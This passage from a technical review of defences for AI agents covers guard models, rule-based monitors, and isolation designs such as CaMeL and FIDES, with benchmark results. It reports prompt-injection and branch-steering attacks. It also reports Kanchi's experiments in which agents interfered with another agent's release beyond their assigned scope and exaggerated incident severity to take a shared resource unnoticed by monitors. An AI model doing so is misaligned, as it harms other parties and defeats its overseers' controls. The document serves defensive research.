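The final system clearly reduces cost, but its reduction in serious attacks is less certain because testers made fewer attempts against it. If it were no better than the older pair, testers would find about 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. These figures are approximate because the attempts were not equally skilled or independent.

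Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a *universal jailbreak*, one that worked on all eight questions. Paid testers found none against the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since reported what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

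### Do the guard and the agent fail together?

The value of a guard depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the model it checks. If the agent's failure rate is a, the guard's is g, and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail is:

a·g + ρ·√(a(1 − a)·g(1 − g))

With the rates from PolicyGym, this gives the 1.2% from before when ρ is zero, and 4.1%, more than three times as much, at a moderate correlation of 0.3. Nobody has measured ρ for a typical agent and guard, but several of these studies provide evidence about what affects it.

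A guard can help even when it runs the same model as the agent. Kang and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review its own calls inside the agent's context, with the same policy and checklist. This raised the score on all tasks from 46% to 50%, while a separate checker running the same model reached 58%. This suggests that a fresh context provides some independence even when the weights are identical. However, self-review and the separate checker differed by only four tasks out of 50, and other wordings of the self-review might have done better.

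Adding a checker that uses different inputs seems to help more than adding another classifier of the same type. Cunningham and colleagues compared errors on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. Two classifiers of different sizes tended to agree, while the probe's scores differed more from theirs, even though all three had trained on similar data. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The team chose the weights for combining scores on the same data it used for the comparison, which favours the combinations somewhat, though equal weights did nearly as well.

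Using a guard from another company is a less certain remedy. In the tests on web agents, pages tuned against one model also worked on agents built on two others more than 80% of the time. Guards can also inherit mistakes through their training data. Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on labels from Claude Sonnet 5. In the released data, Sonnet 5 labelled as compliant 180 of 1,095 calls that the code had classed as violations. The team hasn't established which label was right in each case, but where the code was right, a guard trained on Sonnet's labels could learn to miss the same violations.

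Text that both the agent and its checker read can also make both fail. When Kang and colleagues added one of three fixed manipulations to the customer's messages or to tool results, the number of tasks on which the agent with its checker always refused fell from 24 of 24 to between 21 and 23. Without the checker, it was between 16 and 18. The checker still clearly helped, but nobody had adapted the manipulations to it.

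A shop can reduce this exposure by giving the checker less to read, but a checker that must confirm the customer's consent has to read the customer's messages. It doesn't have to accept the agent's claims about the facts. Both of the checker's wrong approvals in the main airline test happened because it accepted such claims. In one, the agent had claimed that a gift card would cover a fare, and in the other, that a flight existed on the requested date. The booking system's code rejected both calls because the card's balance was too low and there was no such flight.

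## Experiments with fixed checks on an agent's actions

A fixed check applies a single interpretation of the policy, written as code, to every call, whereas a guard model interprets the policy again each time. In theory, the check blocks whatever its rules forbid, as long as every call reaches it. Experiments can measure how well the rules match the written policy and how much useful work an agent can still do under them.

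### From a tool call to a decision

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor that they added to several existing agent systems. In the shop, it would handle an $800 refund in five steps:

1. The agent writes a call to the refund tool, with an order number and an amount.
2. Code wrapped around the tool intercepts the call and suspends it.
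3. The monitor collects the facts it needs, which are the call's arguments, the verified identity of the user, and a record of earlier messages and tool results. It waits until that record is up to date.
4. A rules engine applies the policy to those facts. A rule that denies the call overrides any rule that allows it, and a default applies if no rule matches.
5. The monitor either releases the call to the payment system or blocks it and tells the agent why.

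A policy can allow an action only if the agent has approval. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a group of agents that research the side effects of drugs. Each agent had to register for approval before it queried the US drug regulator's database. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without the monitor and none with it, because blocked agents registered and then tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the average trial took 67 seconds with the monitor and 59 without it. The delay would be longer if an agent had to wait for a person's approval, such as a shop manager's.

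The response to a violation also affects how much work the agent gets done. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared five responses on Agent Security Bench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Response to a violation | Attack success | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Block the action | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0.0% | 44.6% |
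| Explain the rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0.0% | 63.3% |

When the check explained the rule but didn't block the call, some attacks succeeded because the agent could still go ahead. Blocking the call and explaining the rule together worked best. A shop's check should therefore block the $800 refund and tell the agent that a manager can approve it.

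### The refund rule in a policy language

In the style of Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses, the shop's rule might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { resource.customer == context.customer };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { resource.refunded + context.amount > 500 }
unless { resource.refunded + context.amount <= resource.approvedTotal };
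```

Here the resource is the order. The "permit" rule allows refunds on orders that belong to the logged-in customer. The "forbid" rule overrides it when a refund would bring the total refunded on the order above $500, unless a manager has approved at least that total.

The rule counts what the shop has already refunded, so the agent can't get around it by splitting a large refund into small ones. The model supplies only the order number and the amount.

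A programmer might instead record the approval as a yes or no. A manager who approved an $800 refund would then also have allowed the agent to refund $8,000 on that order. Both versions are plausible translations of "refunds over $500 need a manager's approval", and it's unclear from that sentence which one the shop meant.

### Compiling a written policy

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a language model can translate a written policy into fixed checks. Its compiler splits a policy document into clauses and gives them to gemma-4-26B, an open model small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. For each clause, the model chooses a condition from a fixed list, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and names the tools it should restrict. People prepare the list in advance and write the code that tests each condition. The model goes through the policy five times, and the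 compiler keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the runs.

Ordinary code also checks each candidate rule against the tool descriptions and, without consulting a model, repairs or rejects rules that could not work. The table shows what happened to the candidates from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five runs | 79 | 53 |
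| Candidates with a structural defect | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |
| Rejected for a defect or too few votes | 27 | 3 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Final rules | 10 | 5 |

Only 10 of the 79 airline candidates became final rules, and most of the others were duplicates because the model processed the same text five times. The number of sections covered is a better measure of how much of the policy was compiled. The model produced candidates from six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve, so the gate enforces nothing from the other sections.

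The defects were serious. The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools that identify customers, so no agent could have started. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks for a separate set of candidates, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model also produced some defective rules.

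A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to confirm that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule against sending requests for overdue bills, the only bills that should get them. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rule over old conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. A business with records of its agent's work could run the same test before turning on a new rule. But the test needs enough old cases, and no successful run had used the tool that one of the airline rules restricted.

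### What the 66.3% counts

When Yu and colleagues ran an agent without a gate, 66.3% of the changes it attempted broke the airline's policy. The agent, also gemma-4-26B, had the policy in its system prompt and attempted 50 tasks five times each. In those 250 conversations, it made 353 calls to the six tools that can change something, such as a booking. Of these calls, 234 broke at least one of 16 rules that the researchers had written by hand, separately from the compiled ones. The share of conversations with a violation could be quite different, and the count leaves out any part of the policy that the 16 rules don't cover.

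The violation rate also depends heavily on one clause, which requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. If the agent announces two changes and the customer says yes once, the hand-written rules count the second change as a violation. Counting one yes as approval for both lowers the rate to 36.8%. Ten of the 234 violations were attempts to change only the cabin on a basic economy ticket, which the policy allows but the hand-written rules forbid.

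To check their count, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of airline and retail calls against the same clauses. It agreed with the hand-written rules only about half the time. Of 77 disagreements, 43 were about how to interpret the confirmation clause, and 30 were Claude's mistakes about recorded facts, such as whether a flight had already left.

With the gate in place, violations fell sharply on either reading of the clause:

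| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| The same, if one "yes" covers several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

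The remaining violations came almost entirely from gaps in the compiled rules. In retail, 21 of the 40 violations involved two rules that the compiler had missed, one of which limits where a refund may go.

On single attempts, the changes in the task completion rate could have been due to chance, but on the airline tasks, the probability of completing the same task three times in a row rose significantly, from 23.0% to 37.0%. A forbidden booking usually makes the agent fail the task, so blocking it lets the agent try again.

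The researchers then used the same ten airline rules with a different agent, Llama 3.3 70B, and its completion rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. The gated agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations, so at least 89 of its 117 successes involved no change. Kang and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, counted 24 of the 50 tasks as ones where the agent should refuse, so an agent that never changed anything might pass almost half. The gate stopped Llama from making wrong changes, but this result is poor evidence that it helped Llama make the right ones.

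Stronger models gained less, probably because they broke fewer rules to begin with. Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also kept the written policy in the models' prompts. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

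### The cost compared with a checker model

Yu and colleagues also built their own version of PolicyGuard's checker, which reads the whole conversation before each change. In 250 airline conversations, the checker needed 347 extra model calls, and the average conversation took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds with the gate. The gate takes about three millionths of a second per decision. The agent completed about the same share of tasks with either one. It succeeded in all five attempts on 38.0% of tasks with the checker and 32.0% with the gate, but the difference was not significant. With a smaller local model as the checker, that share fell to 16.0%.

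Most of the gate's cost comes before deployment. Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls, which incurred no fees on the company's own hardware and cost $1.02 with a commercial model. The larger expense is preparing the list of conditions and writing code to test them, which Yu and colleagues don't estimate. Their company has kept the compiler and the gate private, so outsiders can't rerun the whole experiment, but they can inspect the published rules and hand-written checker.

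### Proving that the code matches the rule

NOMOS restricts the model to a fixed list of conditions, so it can't express a rule that needs a condition outside that list. VeriGuard instead lets a model write the policy as a Python function, which can express much more but is harder to check. A model also writes constraints that the function must satisfy. For the refund rule, a constraint might be that the function returns "allow" only if the order's total is at most $500 or a manager has approved it.

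The system first looks for ambiguities and asks the user to resolve them. It then generates tests, runs the function on them, and has the model fix any failures. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form:

{conditions before} policy function {conditions after}

The proof must show that if the preconditions hold when the function starts, the postconditions hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises its work, up to a set number of rounds.

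A model wrote both the function and the constraints, so if it misread the refund limit the same way in each, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check the constraints.

VeriGuard has another weak point when the agent is running, because it uses a language model to extract the function's arguments from the agent's text. If that model extracts $80 instead of $800, the verified function will correctly approve an $80 refund, but the agent will pay out $800. The arguments determine the function's decision, so the shop would do better to take the amount directly from the tool call.

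On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard cut the attack success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. This is weaker evidence for formal proof than it appears, because a guard model with the same information also reached zero, and in a test that added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the rate reached zero before the proof step. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that this benchmark forces the attacker's tools on the agent.

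The agent completed 63.3% of the user's tasks with VeriGuard and 40.2% with the guard model. Some of this gap may come from how each system responded to violations, since that choice alone can change task completion by about 25 percentage points. In a separate test of web agents with GPT-4o, VeriGuard caught 99% of forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate.

### Rules about where data came from

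To enforce some rules, the check needs information about what led the agent to make a tool call. An email from the shop's agent to an outside recipient may be harmless if it contains delivery times, but dangerous if a stranger's message prompted it and it contains a customer's address.

FORGE handles such rules by recording every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with links showing which earlier events may have influenced it. Policies use Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. In this example from Palumbo and colleagues, ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and":

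```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule blocks an action that sends something outside, is influenced by untrusted input, and carries sensitive data. Other rules pass these labels along the links. If the agent reads a stranger's email, writes a summary and then drafts a reply, both the summary and the reply count as tainted, no matter how many steps separate them from the email.

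In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini sent secret files to an attacker in all five trials despite an instruction not to leak data. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the trials and still sent a legitimate email in all five.

The labels spread widely because nobody can tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so FORGE treats each message from the model as depending on everything the model has read. Once the agent has opened one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is tainted. A strict policy would then block most of the agent's useful actions. A more selective policy checks, for example, whether the user asked for the action and where individual arguments, such as the recipient's address, came from.

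NOMOS uses simpler rules of the same kind. For example, the agent may pay only people the user has named or who appear in the account's payment history. Both teams tested their rules on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, using fixed attacks and different agents. FORGE's baseline also repeats the user's request to the agent as a reminder.

| Rules and setting | Attack success, before → after | Ordinary tasks completed, before → after |
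|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS, office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| NOMOS, team chat | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| FORGE, selective policy, all four | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE, strict policy, all four | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |

The security gains are large, but so is the loss of legitimate work in some settings. In team chat, for example, people ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted. The agent has to read messages to find the link, and the rule blocks it just as it would block a link planted by an attacker. A bank customer usually names the person to pay, or has paid them before, so the same kind of rule blocks much less legitimate work there. The shop's refund agent is closer to the banking case, because its records already link each order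 to a customer and a card.

The zero for banking means that no payment reached the attacker's account. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the injection still led the agent to pay someone in the payment history, which the policy allows. An attack written with knowledge of the rules also got no money to the attacker in 144 runs, but the attack came from the team that built the gate. That team also wrote the policies, because AgentDojo has none, and loosened the banking policy after seeing which ordinary tasks the original blocked.

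### Commands that don't reveal their effects

The effect of a refund call is clear from its contents, but shell commands, the lines of text that many coding agents use to run programs, can be harder to check. A command such as "run this script" reveals very little, because the script might read any file or contact any website. Judging the command by its text is guesswork, and by the time its effects are visible, it may be too late to stop it.

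*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. Its monitor records the program's requests to the operating system and holds outgoing network requests at a gateway. It translates this record into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", then checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them, the monitor makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards the copy.

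In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory also transferred its "sensitive" label to the report. A check that read only the command would have to treat both uploads alike.

The monitor can't determine exactly how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This avoids missing leaks but causes some false alarms. On two sets of coding tasks, a single policy blocked every attack within Tether's scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. At the higher rate, a developer who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would lose about one a day to a false alarm.

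The 100% result leaves out two kinds of attack. One involves systems that Tether can't trace, such as a separate database, although Tether can block all contact with them. The other does harm without moving data anywhere it shouldn't go. For example, if a coding agent deliberately wrote a faulty discount formula into the shop's website, a rule about file and network access wouldn't block it.

### Permitted but not assigned

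An agent's permissions often cover more than the work delegated to it, because companies usually grant permissions by role but assign work by task. For example, an account may be able to cancel any job on a shared server, even though its user is responsible for only one job that day.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied when agents take actions that they are permitted but not authorized to take. Two copies of the same model worked side by side, each preparing its own software release before a deadline. Each agent's written instructions named its own release, but its permissions also let it cancel or restart the other's. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to interfere with each other. Kanchi defined a *crossing* as any action that changed something assigned to the other agent, and used code to identify crossings from the logs.

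Kanchi varied three things. Some agents earned a reward for their own result, while others competed for a reward of:

50 + (own score − other agent's score) / 2

An agent that had failed would score 0 against the other agent's 100 and earn nothing. If it wrecked the other's release, both would score 0 and it would earn 50. Kanchi also varied whether the prompt listed the harmful action as an option and whether the prompt stated what the agent would gain. The tool for the action was always available. The table gives the number of episodes with a crossing, out of 52 in each condition.

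| Reward | Action on the other's release | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed with payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents' permissions were identical throughout, so permissions alone can't explain the differences. The way the prompt presented the options had a large effect. A developer could reduce crossings by not listing other agents' resources as options, but some could still occur. Even with no crossings in 52 episodes, the true rate could still be about 6%. GLM-5 also returned no text in roughly a third of its calls in two of the conditions where these options weren't listed, so some of its zero counts may reflect missing answers. In a smaller test, where the agents handled security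 incidents, GLM-5 crossed in one of ten episodes without the action being listed, although Kanchi writes that no model did.

The agents may also have had little chance of succeeding honestly. A simulation showed that an agent could finish its release on time without touching the other agent's, but the agent that started behind never did so in 1,247 episodes. This makes the experiment similar to ScopeBench, where agents often broke a rule when following it meant failure.

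Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't cross in any of 100 episodes, though 20 of those came from a condition without the listed action, where crossings were rare anyway. In the most tempting version of the security test, neither newer model crossed in its ten episodes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine of ten. Zero crossings in ten episodes is still compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, and Opus 5.5 may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

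When the newer models explained their refusals, they mentioned harm or fairness about 88% of the time and their assigned scope only about 28% of the time. An agent that refuses mainly to avoid harm might still go outside its scope when it thinks doing so would help.

### Harm from an agent's own task

Kanchi then tested two defences in a revised version of the security setting. Each agent had to resolve its own incident before a deadline, and both needed the same limited resource. The schedule left enough time for both to finish, so an agent could be late only if the other interfered. In the first defence, a fixed monitor compared each action with a record of who was responsible for what. In the second, a judge model read the same record and decided whether to allow the action. The table shows the number of crossings, followed by the number of missed deadlines, in 40 episodes per condition.

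| | No defence | Monitor | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 and 15 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 and 14 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The monitor's zero crossings were expected because it blocks exactly what the study counts as a crossing. The fall in missed deadlines is more useful because it shows that most of the harm came from crossings. With the monitor, both agents finished their work in every episode. The judge did almost as well, but it added 10 to 30 model calls per episode, at about 0.8 seconds each. In a separate demonstration, it also blocked an action that would have helped the other agent, apparently because the action named that agent's incident.

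The monitor depends on an accurate record of assignments. In the experiment, every incident had one clear owner throughout. In a real company, assignments may change several times a day, and people often make them in a conversation or a chat message. If nobody updates the record, the monitor will block the new owner and keep admitting the previous one.

The one remaining missed deadline didn't involve a crossing. The system gave the limited resource to the most severe incident, and each agent could set its own incident's severity. In that episode, one agent exaggerated its incident's severity and took the resource from the other agent. Agents did this in a few episodes under each defence. Neither the monitor nor the judge flagged it, because the agent was changing only its own incident, which was its assigned task.

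A monitor could enforce a rule against exaggeration if it had a reliable, independent severity rating for each incident. Kanchi's simulation includes these ratings, but a company that uses an agent to assess incidents may not have them.

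## Experiments with keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

FORGE lets an agent read a stranger's email and then treats everything the agent writes as tainted. Other designs never show the email to the model that decides what to do. That model plans from the user's request alone, so an instruction hidden in the email can't change the plan. Ordinary software then carries out the plan.

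### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A *privileged* model takes requests from the user and can call tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A *controller*, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email. The controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and returns only the name. When the privileged model sends a command to summarize $VAR1, the controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to show $VAR2 to the user. Neither the email's text nor the summary enters the privileged model's context.

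Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only picks a category from a fixed list, the controller can confirm the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model, because a category name from that list can't carry an injected instruction.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It complicates the software, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. Researchers still developed the idea further. For example, the 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* applies related designs to ten sample applications, from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents.

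### A changed address

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a gap in the two-model pattern and designed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains both. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For the request "send the file Bob asked for to the address in his email", the plan might look like this:

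```
email   = find_email(sender="Bob")
name    = quarantined("Which file does he want?", email, FileName)
address = quarantined("Where should it go?", email, EmailAddress)
file    = open_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The privileged model writes all five lines before any software opens the email. A program called an *interpreter* then runs the lines in order. In the second and third lines, the quarantined model reads the email and one question and must return a value of the stated type. The privileged model never receives those values.

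The interpreter also attaches tags, called *capabilities*, to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it. For this plan, they might be:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| email | Bob's message | The user and Bob |
| name | Derived from the email | The user and Bob |
| address | Derived from the email | The user and Bob |
| file | The user's files, chosen by a name from the email | People the user has shared it with |

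Suppose an attacker puts an instruction into the email that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan still has the same five lines, and as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the injection can only change the value of a variable. But in the original two-model pattern, that is enough to steal the file, because the last line would send it to the attacker.

CaMeL stops this with a rule that the interpreter applies before sending a message: the recipient must be trusted. The address came from an email, so its source doesn't make it trustworthy, and the interpreter checks whether the user has approved it. A legitimate request goes through because Bob's usual address is approved, but if the address is the attacker's, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

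If Bob has just changed his address, the interpreter treats him the same as the attacker. The recipient rule also doesn't cover the file name. If false text in the email made the quarantined model name the wrong file, Bob would receive that file unless a second rule required him to already have permission to read it. That rule would also block an honest request from Bob for any file he couldn't yet open.

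### Labels on data

Computer scientists call this method *information-flow control*: software labels data and restricts where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a Microsoft design called FIDES around it. Each piece of data has one label for trust and another for confidentiality. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any one of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result:

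readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

FIDES applies two main rules to tool calls. An action with real consequences must depend only on trusted data, and a message may go only to people who are allowed to read its contents. An administrator can relax the first rule for individual arguments. For example, the administrator might require trusted data for the decision to send a message and for the choice of recipient, but allow the text of the message to come from a web search.

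The planner in FIDES chooses one action at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole plan in advance. It can read trusted results, but when part of a tool's result is untrusted, the software replaces only that part with a variable name. The planner can choose to read the hidden data, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the rules block most consequential actions after that.

The planner can also have a quarantined model extract a limited answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and add a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The quarantined model returns yes or no, and the planner reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it.

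Costa and colleagues reason that a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one *bit* of information, too little to contain an instruction. But an attacker can sometimes do harm by changing that one bit. If the shop's planner asked whether a complaint was genuine and paid $300 whenever the answer was yes, someone making a false complaint would only have to get a yes.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses labels to loosen the two-model pattern in another way. A second model may use tools, but the labels restrict its tool calls once it has read untrusted text.

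### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, with GPT-4o as both planner and quarantined model. They used a fixed attack in which the attacker knows the agent's tools, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the number of successful attacks and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
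|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Tool results always hidden, no rules | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without rules, FIDES let 21 attacks through because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and continuing as usual. Hiding every result from the planner stopped all the attacks even without rules, but the agent could do little with the results because it could never read them.

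The paper's main result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. But if a company now runs an ordinary agent without rules, switching to FIDES with rules would reduce task completion from an average of about 84% across the four settings to 50%. The paper's introduction reports a loss of only 6.3% from hiding data, before any rules apply. That loss is 23.7 percentage points in the GPT-4o results, so the smaller figure may come from another model.

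Stronger planning models complete more tasks. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, an early reasoning model, up from 41% with the weaker model, because o1 made fewer mistakes with variables. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably fail fewer tasks because of such mistakes.

A better model can't recover every lost task. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether one fixed sequence of actions would work whatever the data contained. No such sequence existed for 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, and about 43% of tasks in banking and team chat. Many banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the rules correctly block the payment.

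The zeros in the table depend on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, which a company can't do for attacks it hasn't seen. They also reviewed AgentDojo's count of successful attacks and excluded attempts that the rules had blocked, actions that the rules allowed, and attacks that changed some text without changing what the agent did.

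### Slower agents and spreading labels

*ToolFence* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo alongside several defences that filter text or add to the prompt, and found CaMeL considerably slower. The privileged model has to write a program, which is longer than a single tool call, and rewrite it if it fails. Each piece of untrusted text also needs another call to the quarantined model.

The privileged model also has to know in advance what each tool's output will look like, because it writes the code that handles the output before the tool runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include this information. The paper adds the missing descriptions and calls this a modest job that a company does once for each set of tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that writing plans in Python also makes them hard to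 analyse before they run, because of features of the language.

Labels also spread further than they need to, as they do in FORGE. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists removing unnecessary labels safely as an open problem. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each tool call, so that the system can drop the other labels. In tests on a small open model, it removed significantly more unnecessary labels than six of seven alternatives, and no attack got through a rule based on the remaining labels. But it failed to keep the right labels in a small share of the attack cases. A guarantee that relied on these estimates would again depend on a fitted method.

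### Agents that operate a screen

Isolation seems least suited to computer-use agents, which normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write a program in advance, with many branches for what might be on the screen. At each branch, a quarantined model looks at the screen, a second quarantined call decides whether a condition holds, such as whether the agent is on the login page, and the interpreter takes the matching branch.

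This makes the programs much longer. CaMeL plans in AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while the plans for operating a computer averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches. About half of each plan covered situations that didn't arise in a given run.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks in ordinary programs such as a browser and a spreadsheet. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed with isolation. The sizes of the three task sets match the number of tasks each agent had solved without it.

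| Agent | Tasks | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, a small open model | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA, a larger open model | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The paper's claim that strong models keep up to 57% of their performance comes from the last column, which assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt. A user who ran the isolated Claude agent once would get 28%. That figure somewhat understates the isolated agent's relative performance, because the ordinary agent would probably also fail some of these tasks on a second try.

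The paper also reports that isolation improved UI-TARS by 19%, from 24.4% of all tasks to 29.0%, but the higher figure allows three attempts. Both figures also include 30 tasks that OSWorld scores as successes by default. Without those tasks, the isolated agent solved 15.0% of the remainder in one attempt and 22.7% in three, compared with about 18% for the ordinary agent. The isolated agent also gets its plans from a separate, stronger model. The three agents' success rates on the same 60 tasks were within about three percentage points of each other, which suggests that the planner matters far more than the model that looks at the screen.

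Writing one plan in advance took far fewer tokens than planning step by step. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and a FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history to the planner again at every step.

Foerster and colleagues left out the rules about data that CaMeL and FIDES normally apply. A rule can restrict an action called "send email", but a click at some point on the screen could send an email, delete a file or do nothing. Without such rules, the design still guarantees that the agent takes only actions in its plan, but not that it follows the right branch of the plan. An attacker who controls part of a web page can mislead the quarantined model about what is on the screen and so choose the branch, which the researchers call *branch steering*. Both attacks of this type that they tried succeeded against defences that cross-checked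 the quarantined model's answers, even with a strict setting that raised many false alarms.

### What an injection adds

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* defines an agent's security by comparing the agent with an imaginary twin, because revealing private information to a stranger is not always a failure. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests, for example, has to tell strangers when its user is free. A definition that forbade all such disclosure would rule out the assistant, and one that listed what it may disclose would need a new list for every task.

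The twin, called the *reference agent*, runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. Let O(s, u) be what an attacker observes from the real agent when the user's secret is s and the attacker's input is u, and let V(s, u) be the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, the real agent is *relatively secure* if:

whenever O(s₁, u) ≠ O(s₂, u) for some u, there is a u′ with V(s₁, u′) ≠ V(s₂, u′)

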